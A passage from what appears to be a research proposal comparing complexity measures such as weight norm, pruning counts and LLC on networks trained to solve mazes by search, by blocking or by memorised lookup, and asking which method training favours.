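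5. *Compute the measures on both copies.* Include the weight norm at its best scaling, geometric complexity, the compressed size for a fixed rise in loss, the number of weights that survive pruning, and the LLC of the whole network and of its recurrent part.
6. *Vary the conditions.* Repeat everything with many random seeds and several widths and maze sizes. For a comparison with lookup, train a further copy to memorise a fixed set of mazes, and compare all three on that set only.

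The first two copies have the same parameter count, and the shortest program and smallest Boolean circuit for their outputs on valid mazes are also the same, so these measures can't distinguish them. For the other measures, the difference between the methods would have to have the same sign in every condition and be larger than the variation between seeds.

For a few mazes, lookup might score lower on a complexity measure than any general method, but the ranking could reverse as the number of mazes grows, as it did in the regression study. The measure could still help predict when search appears, but it couldn't identify search without information about the task.

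This would show only whether a measure distinguishes the methods. Finding out which method training favours would also require training many networks from random weights without guidance and counting how often each method appears among those with equal loss. The third step provides some evidence too, because a copy might switch methods once the guidance stops. If copies often switched from search to blocking but rarely the other way, a measure that training penalises should generally be lower for blocking. If a measure were lower for search, training would either not penalise it here or penalise it too weakly to determine the outcome.

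The main weakness of this design is that researchers would install the methods instead of letting them develop. Imitation might leave unnecessary structure behind, which would give an installed search an unusually large norm or LLC. Networks that learned either method without guidance would make a better comparison, if enough of them appeared.
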